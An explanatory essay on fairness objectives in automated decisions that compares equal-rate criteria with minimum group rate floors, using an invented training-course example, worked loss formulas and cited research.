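# Minimum group rates versus equal group rates as fairness objectives

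## Group rates, gaps and minimum levels

In the study of automated decisions, group fairness concerns how often members of different groups receive a given decision. A bank that scores loan applicants, a hospital that picks patients for screening or a university that ranks candidates can calculate the share of each group that it selects, then adjust its algorithm to change those shares. It can require the same share in every group, or it can set a minimum share, raise any group below it, and leave any differences above it alone. Both approaches often help the group that does worse, but they can also lead to opposite choices from the same figures, as a small invented example shows.

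A city offers places on a training course to people in two groups, A and B, of 1,000 each. Without a fairness objective, it would offer places to 60% of A and 30% of B, because it expects that policy to produce the best results. It has also set a floor, or minimum rate, of 40% for every group.

### From a score to a rate

Most systems of this kind give each person a score rather than a direct yes or no. Here the score estimates how likely that person is to finish the course, and the city picks a cut-off and offers places to everyone above it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a tutorial for developers, explains this step with a spam filter. Two emails score 0.99 and 0.51. At a cut-off of 0.5 both go to the spam folder, and at 0.95 only the first does. A higher cut-off generally means fewer positive decisions, both right and wrong, so the filter sends fewer genuine emails to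 the spam folder but lets more spam through. Likewise, if the city lowers the cut-off for group B, it will offer places to more people who would finish the course and more who would not.

Suppose that the city's preferred policy works out like this:

| | A, offered | A, not offered | B, offered | B, not offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would finish | 480 | 120 | 240 | 160 |
| Would not finish | 120 | 280 | 60 | 540 |
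| Total | 600 | 400 | 300 | 700 |

Three group rates follow from these counts. They differ only in whom they count.

| Rate | Share who get an offer, among... | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | the whole group | 600 of 1,000 = 60% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| True positive rate (or recall) | those who would finish | 480 of 600 = 80% | 240 of 400 = 60% |
| False positive rate | those who would not finish | 120 of 400 = 30% | 60 of 600 = 10% |

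The gap is the difference between two groups' rates. Here it is 30 percentage points for selection rates and 20 for true positive rates. The city can calculate selection rates from its own list of offers. The other two rates depend on the true outcome, which the city learns for the people it admits but never learns for most of the people it turns away.

"Positive" means only that the system assigned someone to the target class. A positive is good for the applicant when it is an offer of a place but bad when it is a prediction of loan default, so both error rates have opposite meanings for applicants in the two cases. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, calls this a frequent source of confusion.

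### Two ways of asking for equal rates

Demographic parity is the requirement that the selection rate be the same in every group:

P(offer | group A) = P(offer | group B)

Barocas and colleagues also give a relaxed version, which lets one group's rate trail the other's by a small fixed amount. If that amount is five percentage points, rates of 60% and 55% would pass.

Equal opportunity puts the same demand on the true positive rate:

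P(offer | would finish, group A) = P(offer | would finish, group B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the criterion that name and used loans to explain it. People who will repay should have the same chance of getting a loan regardless of group, and the criterion requires nothing for people who will default. (A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates.) They objected to demographic parity because a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the approval rates match. They also objected that when groups differ in how many people would repay, demographic parity rules out even a perfect forecast of who will.

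An example from Google's *Fairness* tutorial illustrates both complaints. Of 100 university applicants, 80 belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority, and 35 and 15 of them, respectively, are qualified. The university admits 16 majority and 4 minority applicants, all qualified. This satisfies demographic parity, since 20% of each group is admitted, but a qualified majority applicant has a 46% chance of admission and a qualified minority applicant 27%. Another page of Google's *Fairness* material changes the admissions to 14 and 6. Qualified applicants from either group then have a 40% chance, which satisfies equal opportunity, but the selection rates are now 17.5% and 30%. If the university had room for all 50 qualified applicants and could identify them perfectly, it would admit 44% of the majority and 75% of the minority, which satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity.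 Both criteria can be met at once, and Google gives a set of counts where they are, but meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other.

Which one to ask for depends largely on how far the institution trusts its label, the recorded outcome that stands in for merit. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a software package for measuring fairness, says that demographic parity rests on the assumption that the data either misrepresent the world or accurately represent an unjust one. Equal opportunity requires a sound label. Suppose that few people in B finish the city's course because the classes clash with their working hours. The label "would finish" then partly measures the timetable, and equal true positive rates would carry that effect into the offers.

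### Floors

A minimum can be set for any of these rates. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, proposed minimum rate constraints, which apply where low selection rates or low recall harm people and require every group to reach a set minimum but not to have equal rates. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that this is a family of criteria, since someone still has to choose which quantity the minimum applies to.

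The effect of a floor depends on which rate it applies to, so a city that announces a 40% floor also needs to name the rate. A group's shortfall is the amount by which its rate lies below the floor, or zero if the rate is at or above it. With the 40% floor on selection rates, B has a shortfall of 10 points, or 100 offers. With the same floor on true positive rates, neither group has a shortfall, because the preferred policy already reaches 80% and 60%.

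Another difference is that a gap depends on two groups' rates, while a shortfall depends on one group's rate and the minimum level. If the city cut A's selection rate from 60% to 45%, the gap would halve to 15 points, but B's shortfall would not change.

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces equal-rate criteria to American research on school and employment tests in the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In 1971 Richard Darlington briefly described the condition that test scores are uncorrelated with group membership, which is close to demographic parity. In 1973 Nancy Cole defined fairness as equal true positive rates, about four decades before Hardt and colleagues did. This research had largely ended by the close of the 1970s, with no agreement on which criterion to prefer. Researchers studying discrimination in machine learning later arrived at much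 the same criteria.

Minimum group rates have different origins from equal group rates. One is network engineering, where engineers have long had to guarantee each user some minimum of service. Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, describe devices that compete for one wireless channel. The scheduler tries to deliver the most valuable data while letting each device transmit in at least a set fraction of rounds over the long run. The devices need not transmit equally often, and their minimums may differ. The other origin is the moral view that what matters is everyone having enough. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) turned that view into a test for groups, under which inequalities between groups are acceptable once each group's expected benefit reaches a minimum level. But a minimum for a group does not guarantee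 that each member has enough. With B at 40%, 600 of its members still have no place. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* therefore treats the group minimum as a check for structural injustice between groups, which is a weaker claim than that everyone has enough.

### Constraints and penalties

Either idea comes in a hard form and a soft one.

| | Hard form | Soft form |
|---|---|---|
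| Equal rates | Equal-rate constraint: the gap must be zero, or within a small tolerance | Gap penalty: a cost that grows with the gap |
| Minimum rate | Minimum rate constraint: no group may have a shortfall | Shortfall penalty: a cost that grows with the shortfall |

A constraint rules out some policies entirely. Under a minimum rate constraint of 40%, the city may not choose 60/30 (60% of A and 30% of B), however good its results. A penalty leaves every policy available but counts against some of them, and the city weighs that penalty against everything else it cares about.

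Suppose each extra percentage point of offers to B worsens the city's results by one unit. This is the decision-maker's loss, what the institution gives up by leaving its preferred policy. If the shortfall penalty is half a unit per point, raising B's rate by a point adds one unit of loss and removes only half a unit of penalty, so the city stays at 30% and accepts the penalty. If the penalty is two units per point, each step adds one unit of loss and removes two units of penalty, so the city raises B's rate to 40%, where no shortfall remains. Under the constraint, B gets 40% however large the loss, provided that some available policy can deliver it.

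Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks, argue that the soft form is often the wrong default for a requirement that is meant to be non-negotiable. A penalty weight sets a rate of exchange rather than a level, so engineers tend to need trial and error to find an acceptable weight. The worry about accountability doesn't seem to me to depend on technical detail. A developer whose model is supposed to have no fairness gap can accept a small one in return for accuracy, then report only the accuracy. Lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, whereas other people can see and object to a floor being lowered from 40% to 35%.

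They accept that a penalty may be the better tool for a soft preference or for one goal among several, and they concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. They also exempt from their criticism the classical methods that penalize only violations of a requirement. A shortfall penalty works the same way. It answers part of their complaint because the 40% figure stays in the formula, where anyone can compare it with B's actual rate. It doesn't answer all of it, because B never reached 40% with a penalty of half a unit per point.

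The choice between a constraint and a penalty reflects a disagreement about what a fairness requirement is for. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) distinguishes people who treat such requirements as moral rules, binding whatever the consequences, from people who treat them as rough guides to good outcomes. Those who see a moral rule have an obvious reason to want a constraint. Those who see a rough guide will want to weigh how much a point of shortfall matters against what must be given up to remove it, and a penalty can express that tradeoff.

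### Three policies compared

Now take the city's preferred policy and two alternatives, with the floor on selection rates.

| Policy (A/B) | Offers to A | Offers to B | Gap | Shortfall of A | Shortfall of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/30 | 600 | 300 | 30 points | 0 | 10 points |
| 30/30 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 60/40 | 600 | 400 | 20 points | 0 | 0 |

An official who wants the smallest gap ranks them 30/30, then 60/40, then 60/30. A colleague who wants the smallest total shortfall ranks them 60/40, then 60/30, then 30/30. The first official's best policy is the second one's worst. (If the colleague looks only at the largest shortfall in any group, 60/30 and 30/30 tie at 10 points, and 60/40 still wins.)

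Moving from 60/30 to 30/30 closes the gap by taking places from 300 people in A and gives none to anyone in B, which is levelling down. Moving from 60/30 to 60/40 gives places to 100 more people in B and takes none away. Both officials count this as an improvement, since it shrinks both the gap and the shortfall. At 60/40 they disagree again. The colleague's objective is met, but the first official still wants to close the remaining 20-point gap, either by raising B further or by cutting A.

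Neither ranking includes the decision-maker's loss. The 60/40 policy needs 1,000 offers, while the preferred policy needed 900. If the city can make only 900 offers, the extra 100 for B must come from A, which gives 50/40, with no shortfall and a gap of 10 points. A 45/45 policy also uses 900 offers and fully satisfies both officials, but people in A receive 150 fewer offers than under the preferred policy.

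## How the two objectives are written and what each rewards

The official who wants the smallest gap and the colleague who wants the smallest shortfall have both ignored what each policy costs the city. Once they count that cost, each view becomes a formula with a best policy. Write a for A's selection rate and b for B's, both in percentage points, and suppose that the decision-maker's loss is

L = (a − 60)² + (b − 30)²

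The loss is zero at 60/30, the city's preferred policy, and grows as either rate moves away from it. Because the differences are squared, each further point adds more to the loss than the one before. Raising B from 30% to 31% adds 1 unit, while raising it from 39% to 40% adds 19. This is more realistic than adding the same amount for every point, because the first extra offers go to people just below the cut-off, who are nearly as likely to finish the course as those just above it, and later offers go to people with progressively lower scores. Similarly, when the city cuts A's rate, it first turns away people who only just made the cut-off, and loses little by it.

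The formula does not limit the total number of offers, so the city can raise one group's rate without lowering the other's. Several of the results would change if the number of places were fixed.

### Equal rates, exactly or nearly

The strictest equal-rate constraint is

minimise L subject to a = b

Many policies have equal rates, including 0/0 and 100/100. Mittelstadt and colleagues call equal-rate criteria underspecified for this reason, and note that developers in practice choose among the qualifying models by accuracy. The city chooses the equal-rate policy with the lowest loss. At a common rate of x, the loss is (x − 60)² + (x − 30)², which is lowest at x = 45, so the city picks 45/45 at a loss of 450. Half of that loss comes from lowering A's rate by 15 points and half from raising B's by 15.

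The common rate is halfway between the groups' original rates only because the loss weights the two groups equally. Suppose instead that it weights changes to B's rate four times as heavily, so that the loss is (a − 60)² + 4(b − 30)². The best common rate is then 36%, so B gains 6 points and A loses 24. How much B gains from an equal-rate constraint therefore depends on how heavily the city weights changes to B's rate. With a 40% floor, B would get 40% under either loss.

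Exact equality is rare in practice, so most developers allow a tolerance. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, wrote the tolerant version in a general form that covers true positive rates, error rates and other measures. For selection rates it is

|a − b| ≤ ε

With a tolerance of 20 points, the city chooses 55/35, at a loss of 50. With a tolerance of 10, it chooses 50/40, at a loss of 200. Each time, it changes both groups' rates by the same amount and stops as soon as the gap is within the tolerance.

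A developer can also state the tolerance as a ratio, for example by requiring the lower rate to be at least four-fifths of the higher one. The city would then choose roughly 51/41, at a loss of about 198. B's rate changes a little more than A's here, because lowering A's rate by one point lowers the rate B must reach by only 0.8 of a point.

At rates as high as the city's, the two kinds of tolerance lead to similar policies, but at low rates they can give very different results. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants as likely to reoffend. The difference of one percentage point looks negligible, but Black defendants face twice the risk of a false label. A model within 10% on the ratio is also within 10 percentage points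 on the difference, but the reverse does not hold. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason to prefer the difference. They also asked five sets of authors why they had trained their models on the difference, and all five had simply followed earlier papers.

### Charging for the gap

A gap penalty adds a price to the loss:

minimise L + m|a − b|

The weight m is the penalty for each percentage point of gap between the two groups' rates. The city narrows the gap as long as doing so reduces the penalty by more than it increases the loss. When B's rate is b, raising it slightly increases the loss by 2(b − 30) per point, so B's rate settles at 30 + m/2. By the same reasoning, A's rate settles at 60 − m/2. The two rates meet at 45% when m reaches 30.

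Squaring the gap, so that the penalty is m(a − b)², gives a different pattern.

| Weight m | Linear gap penalty (A/B) | Squared gap penalty (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5/30.5 | 50/40 |
| 7 | 56.5/33.5 | 46/44 |
| 20 | 50/40 | 45.4/44.6 |
| 30 | 45/45 | 45.2/44.8 |

The weights in the two columns are on different scales, since one multiplies points and the other multiplies squared points. The important difference is at the end of each column, where the linear penalty produces exact equality at a finite weight and the squared penalty never quite does. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (Montaseri and Gohari, 2024) proves this for a general model of an institution that selects the most qualified people and pays a penalty for unequal selection rates. When the gap is tiny, closing the rest of it barely reduces a squared penalty, but the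 institution still has to turn away good candidates or accept poor ones to do so.

They also found that a small penalty may have no effect. Their model has a limited number of qualification levels, none exactly at the point where the institution is indifferent, so even the first changed decision brings some loss. If that change reduces the penalty by less than the loss, the institution changes nothing. The city, by contrast, always responds a little, because its first changes lose it almost nothing. The weight needed to get a response depends on the current gap if the penalty is squared, but not if it is linear. A squared penalty whose weight was set for a wide gap might therefore no longer work on a narrower one.

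Montaseri and Gohari mention another variant that penalizes only the part of the gap above a tolerated level. If the city tolerates a gap of 20 points, it moves to 55/35 at a weight of 10 and stays there at any higher weight. Like a shortfall penalty, the formula ignores everything on the acceptable side of a threshold. But the threshold applies to the gap between the groups, not to each group's rate, and the city still reaches it partly by lowering A's rate, while B remains 5 points below the 40% floor.

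Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, applied a gap penalty to money. They considered a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that might pay for clients' rides to court. If the office had about $80,000 and bought as many extra court appearances as it could, it would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse and their rides cost more. Their objective is

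expected benefit − the sum over groups of λ × |average spending on the group − average spending on everyone|

Comparing each group with the overall average makes it easy to include many groups, each with its own weight λ. With two groups of equal size and equal weights, this is equivalent to penalizing the gap between them. The penalty applies to a group above the average just as it does to a group below. The office could therefore reduce the penalty by spending less on white clients, even if it didn't spend the savings on anyone else.

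### Setting a floor

A minimum rate constraint with a floor of f is

minimise L subject to a ≥ f and b ≥ f

| Floor | Policy (A/B) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60/30 | 0 |
| 40% | 60/40 | 100 |
| 45% | 60/45 | 225 |
| 60% | 60/60 | 900 |
| 70% | 70/70 | 1,700 |

A floor of up to 60% changes only B's rate. A floor of 45% gives B the same rate as exact equality at half the loss, because it doesn't lower A's rate. Likewise, the 10-point tolerance raised B's rate to 40% at a loss of 200, while a floor of 40% does so at a loss of 100. At a loss of 441, slightly less than that of exact equality, the city could choose rates of 60% for A and 51% for B. People in both groups would then have a better chance of a place than at 45% each, but the city would have to make 1,110 offers instead of 900.

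However, a floor can be too low to have any effect. A 30% floor lets the city keep its current rates of 60% for A and 30% for the other group, which an equal-rate constraint would forbid. A 60% floor equalizes the rates without lowering A's, but with twice the loss of setting both rates to 45%.

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, placed floors and equal rates in a single family. Most of them worked at Google, and they wanted a common way to write down the goals that developers set for a classifier. They used what they call rate constraints, which are limits on the shares of chosen sets of people whom the classifier marks positive or negative. Two of their fairness goals, for every group k, are

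statistical parity: p⁺(Dₖ) = p⁺(D)

minimum coverage: p⁺(Dₖ) ≥ κ

Here p⁺ is the share of a set that receives a positive decision, Dₖ is the group, D is everyone and κ is the floor. Statistical parity is another name for demographic parity, and minimum coverage is a floor on the selection rate. If the set contains only qualified people, the same formula becomes a floor on the true positive rate. One example is a classifier that awards free school lunches and has to find at least 95% of the neediest students. The paper also shows how to write a floor on precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct.

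A minimum accuracy goal requires the classifier to be right about at least a set share of each group. Its proponents had encountered it in practice but not in the research literature. They argue that some groups may be much easier to classify than others, and that the only classifier with equal accuracy across such groups may be a useless one that does equally badly for everyone.

Cotter and colleagues preferred constraints to penalties partly because a requirement to find, say, at least 80% of the relevant cases in India means the same thing however many other goals a developer adds, while penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways. Mittelstadt and colleagues later coined the term "minimum rate constraints" and defended their use on moral grounds.

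### Charging for the shortfall

The soft form of a floor is a shortfall penalty:

minimise L + m × [max(0, f − a) + max(0, f − b)]

B's shortfall is max(0, f − b). The squared version squares each shortfall before adding them. With a floor of 40%, A stays at 60% under both versions, and B's rate varies as follows.

| Weight m | B's rate, linear penalty | B's rate, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 35% |
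| 4 | 32% | 38% |
| 9 | 34.5% | 39% |
| 20 | 40% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 40% | 39.8% |

Under the linear penalty, B gains half a point for each unit of weight and reaches the 40% floor at a weight of 20, which equals the city's loss per point as B approaches 40%. Raising the weight further has no effect because there is no shortfall left to penalize. Higher floors need higher weights, such as 30 for a floor of 45% and 60 for a floor of 60%. An official who wants to be sure of reaching the floor must therefore know the city's loss fairly well or set the weight very high.

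Under the squared penalty, B approaches 40% without reaching it, for the same reason that a squared gap penalty never produces exact equality. The squared penalty is therefore a poor choice if the city has promised to meet the floor. When several groups are below the floor, however, it gives the city much more reason to begin with the group that is furthest behind. Suppose that B is at 30% and a third group, C, is at 38%. Under the linear penalty, a one-point rise counts the same for either group. Under the squared penalty, a one-point rise removes 19 units for B (10² − 9²) and 3 for C (2² − 1²).

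The linear form also appears in work on online allocation, where requests arrive one at a time and someone must decide on each before seeing the next. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2021), in *Regularized Online Allocation Problems*, considered websites that have promised each advertiser a certain number of ad views. Their "above-target consumption" formula adds a reward of

c × min(amount delivered, target)

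Each extra view earns c until the advertiser has what it was promised, and nothing after that. The smaller of b and f equals f minus the shortfall, so with a fixed target, maximising this reward is the same as minimising a penalty of c times the shortfall. Each advertiser can have its own target and c. A city could also set these separately for each group, though it would then have to explain why a point of shortfall matters more in one group than in another.

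### Caps on harmful rates

When the decision or result harms people, the minimum becomes a maximum. If h is the harmful rate and u is the highest acceptable level, the constraint is h ≤ u and the penalty grows with max(0, h − u). An error rate of at most 10% is the same requirement as an accuracy of at least 90%, and the city's minimum true positive rate of 40% means that it can turn away at most 60% of would-be finishers. Balseiro and colleagues also include this version, which they call "below-target consumption", for computing firms that want to avoid overloading their servers.

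Bounded group loss is the best-known cap of this kind in machine learning. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, studied systems that predict a number, such as a student's first-year college average, rather than a yes-or-no outcome. They required the average prediction error to stay below a set level in every group. Like Cotter and colleagues, they objected that requiring equal errors can force a system to do worse for every group to match the one that is hardest to predict. They also proposed using the cap as a diagnostic. If no available model can bring a group's error below the cap, the developer needs more data about that group or more informative measurements of its members.

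A group's average error may not show which mistakes the group suffers. *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (Hu, Wu and Smith, 2022) therefore sets separate caps for people with different true outcomes. For the training course, one cap would limit wrong rejections among people who would finish, and another would limit wrong offers among people who would not. Meeting both caps also limits the overall error rate. In B, where 40% would finish, caps of 30% on wrong rejections and 10% on wrong offers keep the overall rate at or below 18%.

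In the reoffending example, the false positive rate is 2% for Black defendants and 1% for white defendants. A developer could close this gap by wrongly flagging more white defendants, which helps no Black defendant. A cap on each group's rate gives the developer no reason to do that. But a cap of 3% would leave both rates as they are, with Black defendants still at twice the risk. Only a cap below 2% would require any improvement.

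A floor on accuracy is equivalent to a cap on error, and the difference between two groups is the same size for either rate, but the ratio is not. Two groups with error rates of 2% and 1% have accuracies of 98% and 99%. The difference is one percentage point either way, yet the ratio is 0.5 for error and about 0.99 for accuracy. Anyone who writes a tolerance as a ratio therefore has to choose whether it applies to error or accuracy.

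### Raising the lowest rate

Maximin needs no floor:

maximise min(a, b)

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* gives a more general test, which a rule passes if no other available rule would give the worst-off group a higher expected benefit.

The benefit here is a selection rate, though that 2025 definition allows other benefits. On its own, the objective leads to 100/100, at a loss of 6,500, so an institution has to combine it with the loss.

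One way is to limit the loss and raise the lowest rate as far as that limit allows. With a limit of 100, the city can raise the lowest rate to 40%, at 60/40. With a limit of 225, it can raise it to 45%, at 60/45. These are the same policies that floors of 40% and 45% produced, and Agarwal and colleagues note the same equivalence for bounded group loss. An official can therefore set either the minimum rate or the loss limit and calculate the other.

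The other way is to reward the lowest rate with a weight:

minimise L − m × min(a, b)

B's rate then rises by half a point per unit of weight, as it did under the linear shortfall penalty, but it continues past 40% and meets A's at 60% when the weight is 60. At higher weights both rates rise together, reaching 65% at a weight of 80. Maximin can thus produce equal rates by raising B's.

A floor that no group can reach has much the same effect. If the floor is 100%, the largest shortfall is 100 minus the lowest rate, so shrinking it means raising the lowest rate. Hu and colleagues use this approach to turn their own method into an existing one for helping the worst-off group. They set the cap on every group's error to zero and drop overall accuracy from the objective.

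### Why equal-rate objectives level down

The objectives differ most clearly in what they reward when the city changes one rate by a single point.

| Change | Gap | Total shortfall (floor of 40%) | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 60/30, raise B | Falls by 1 | Falls by 1 | Rises by 1 |
| From 60/30, lower A | Falls by 1 | No change | No change |
| From 60/30, raise A | Rises by 1 | No change | No change |
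| From 60/42, raise B | Falls by 1 | No change | Rises by 1 |
| From 60/42, lower A | Falls by 1 | No change | No change |

A city that pays for the gap between group rates can save money by raising B's rate or lowering A's. It will normally do both, because the first few points of change cost little in either group. Reaching 60/60 would mean raising B by 30 points, with the first 15 costing 225 and the next 15 costing 675. After the first 15, the city could instead close the remaining gap by cutting A by 15 points, which costs only 225, so a city that wants equal rates at the lowest cost will cut A.

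Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the same mechanism in classifiers, which usually attach a degree of confidence to each label. Changing an uncertain label moves a group's rate as much as changing a confident one, but reduces expected accuracy much less. Because both groups contain uncertain cases, the most accurate way to equalize the rates is to accept some uncertain cases that the classifier rejected in the worse-off group and reject some uncertain cases that it accepted in the better-off group. This harms the better-off group even if no one intends it. They cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this method is optimal when the confidence scores are reliable, and they found the same pattern when they ran the standard examples of two popular fairness toolkits.

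The move from 60/30 to 45/45 combines two changes. Raising B to 45% helps 150 people in B and costs the city 225. Cutting A to 45% is the levelling down. It takes places from 150 people in A, costs the city another 225 and doesn't help B, since B could have had 45% anyway. An advocate of equal rates can reply that the cut removes a 15-point gap in access to training, which may be unjust in itself. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it should be willing to defend the cut on those grounds rather than present it as help for B.

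Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, proved that the contrast doesn't depend on the city's numbers. In their model, a lender sets a separate cut-off for each of two groups and divides weight between fairness and its own loss. If fairness means a small gap between the groups, more weight on fairness never lowers the worse-off group's acceptance rate and never raises the better-off group's. If fairness means a good result for the worst-off group, more weight never lowers either group's rate. The proof holds whether every rejection counts as a harm or only rejections of people who would repay.

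When the groups have to share one model, an equal-rate constraint can go beyond leveling down and hurt both groups. Hu and Chen studied a classifier that applies one decision boundary to everyone, and measured each group's welfare by how many of its members receive a positive decision. Whenever the constraint had any effect, tightening the tolerance made the developer worse off, and in some cases it also left both groups with fewer positive decisions. This cannot happen in the city's case, because the city can adjust each group's rate separately and would never gain by cutting B's.

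A rule can also cause levelling down without anyone intending it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement over who sees its ads. Meta can satisfy the settlement's measures by showing ads for opportunities to fewer people, and the evaluation found that the system reduced exposure to these ads. The settlement did not require Meta to maintain the total number of views.

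A floor removes the reward for cutting A's rate but doesn't forbid cutting it. The city keeps A at 60% only because that rate minimizes its loss. If the city came to prefer 45% for A, a 40% floor would let it take away 150 places without penalty. Cotter and colleagues describe a constraint called "no lost benefits" that would prevent this. It requires a new classifier to give each group positive decisions at least as often as the old one did, so each group's previous rate becomes its own floor. For the city, that means at least 60% for A and 30% for B. If the city combines this constraint with a 40% floor, it still chooses 60/40. If it combines it with an equal-rate constraint, it can no longer choose 45/45, and the remaining policy with the lowest loss is 60/60, at 900.

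## Whether every group wants the outcome equally

The formulas so far treat every place on the course as equally valuable, whoever gets it. That makes sense if people in A and B want places equally and gain about as much from them. If they don't, two groups with equal selection rates may be unequally well off, and a gap between their rates may be harmless.

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, observed that most work in the field "assumes a uniform valuation of decision outcomes across different populations". Binns thought this might be safe for loans and jobs, but not for recommender systems, which choose among many options that people rank differently. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) states the assumption more exactly, arguing that demographic parity is appropriate only if the decision itself is what benefits people and everyone deserves that benefit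 equally. Equal opportunity requires the assumption only for people with a good true outcome, such as borrowers who would repay, but a loan must still be worth the same to each of them.

### How the assumption can fail

People may have different tastes. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, imagine a university that arranges one job interview for each of three equally qualified students, who each prefer a different one of three employers. If the university must give similar students similar chances, it cannot send each to their favourite. With the same lottery for all three, only one student on average gets their first choice. They prove that this requirement can reduce the total benefit by a factor as large as the number of options.

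People may also want the same thing but need it to different degrees. A loan matters more to someone who cannot borrow elsewhere. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis et al., 2026) points out that rejecting a qualified applicant often does more harm in a disadvantaged group, whose members tend to have fewer alternatives. Suppose that everyone wants a place on the city's course, but that a rejection harms a person in B twice as much as it harms a person in A. At 45/45 the city turns away 550 people in each group, so B suffers twice the total harm. Differences in need can therefore justify a higher rate for B than for A, while differences in taste may justify a lower one.

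Finally, the outcome may harm some of the people who receive it. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* gives the example of a drug that cures cancer but causes serious side effects in some patients. Over the following year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. Treatment therefore lowers the expected loss only for patients with more than a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, so the hospital treats only those patients. Fewer patients in the minority group meet that standard.

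To equalize treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients who can expect to do worse with the drug, withhold it from majority patients who can expect to do better with it, or both. For example, a minority patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects has an expected loss of 0.56 with treatment and 0.4 without. A minimum treatment rate would let the hospital keep treating those majority patients, but if it were above the minority group's current rate, it would still push the hospital to treat minority patients against their interests.

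### When fewer people in one group want a place

Suppose 800 people in A and 400 in B want a place on the course, and the city makes offers only to people who want one. Wanting a place is separate from being likely to finish, so some of the 400 in B would drop out. The served share is the proportion of people wanting a place who get one.

| Policy (A/B) | Served share of A | Served share of B |
|---|---|---|
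| 60/30 | 600 of 800 = 75% | 300 of 400 = 75% |
| 60/40 | 600 of 800 = 75% | 400 of 400 = 100% |
| 45/45 | 450 of 800 = 56% | Impossible: 450 places for 400 people |
| 40/40 | 400 of 800 = 50% | 400 of 400 = 100% |

At 60/30, the city serves both groups equally well, and the 30-point gap in selection rates comes entirely from demand. Equality at 45% would need 450 people in B to take places. If the rule counts only places that people take up, the highest possible common rate is 40%. Reaching it means cutting A to 400 places, at a loss of 500. The city would then serve everyone in B who wants a place, but only half of the people in A who want one.

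A floor of 40% is just possible, but it requires all 400 people in B, including those least likely to finish. A floor of 45% is impossible. So a floor also assumes something about demand, but only that enough people in each group want the outcome to fill the minimum. Beyond that, demand can differ between the groups by any amount, whereas under an equal-rate constraint any difference could be a reason to cut someone's places.

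### Adjusting the rule for demand

The most direct remedy is to count only people who want a place:

P(place | wants a place, group A) = P(place | wants a place, group B)

The 60/30 policy satisfies this. The city could make the same change to a floor, but would then have to reset the floor's level. A floor of 40% of those who want a place guarantees B only 160 places, fewer than the 300 it already has.

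Another remedy is to count offers instead of places taken. The city could then make 450 offers in each group and satisfy an equal-rate constraint even if some people in B declined. It would not need to know who wants a place, and some people might learn from the offer that the course is open to them. But the results can still be very unequal. If the city chose the 450 people in B without considering whether they wanted a place, only about 180 would accept, fewer than the 300 served at 60/30.

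The city could also keep counting places and lower the floor, say to 35%. That is easy to administer and allows for people who don't want the course. But 50 people in B who do want a place could then go without one, and the city's rule would be based on the current level of demand. I think counting only those who want a place fits the problem best when the city has good information about demand. Counting offers is a useful second measure when it doesn't.

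### Preference-based criteria

Kim and colleagues proposed a more formal remedy, preference-informed statistical parity, which allows departures from demographic parity that the people affected prefer. To test a policy, hold A's decisions fixed and look for an alternative set of decisions for B. The policy passes if some alternative meets two conditions:

- B's selection rate under the alternative equals A's.
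- Every member of B likes their actual decision at least as much as the one they would get under the alternative.

The 60/30 policy passes. Under the alternative, the city keeps its 300 offers to B and makes 300 more to people in B who don't want a place. Those people are no worse off without the offers, and nothing changes for anyone else. If everyone in B wanted a place, 60/30 would fail, because any alternative with 600 offers to B would give at least 300 people something they want and don't have.

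The test also passes a policy of 60/0. In the alternative, B's offers now go to the 600 people who don't want a place. They prefer to have no offer, and the 400 who do want a place are rejected either way. The city could therefore shut B out completely, leaving its served share at zero, and still pass. This weakness comes from using demographic parity as the reference point, since demographic parity counts offers regardless of whether the people who get them want them.

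*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) bases fairness on the preferences of whole groups. Its preferred treatment criterion requires that no group would get more positive decisions under another group's decision rule than under its own. Using one cut-off for everyone would automatically satisfy this criterion in the city's case, however large the gap in selection rates.

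Their other criterion, preferred impact, requires each group to get at least as many positive decisions as it would under a chosen equal-rate policy. If that policy is 45/45, preferred impact is the same as a 45% floor for both groups, and the city would choose 60/45. If the city's loss weights changes to B's rate four times as heavily, so that its best equal-rate policy is 36/36, the floor is only 36%. B's protection therefore depends on how much loss equal rates would have caused the institution.

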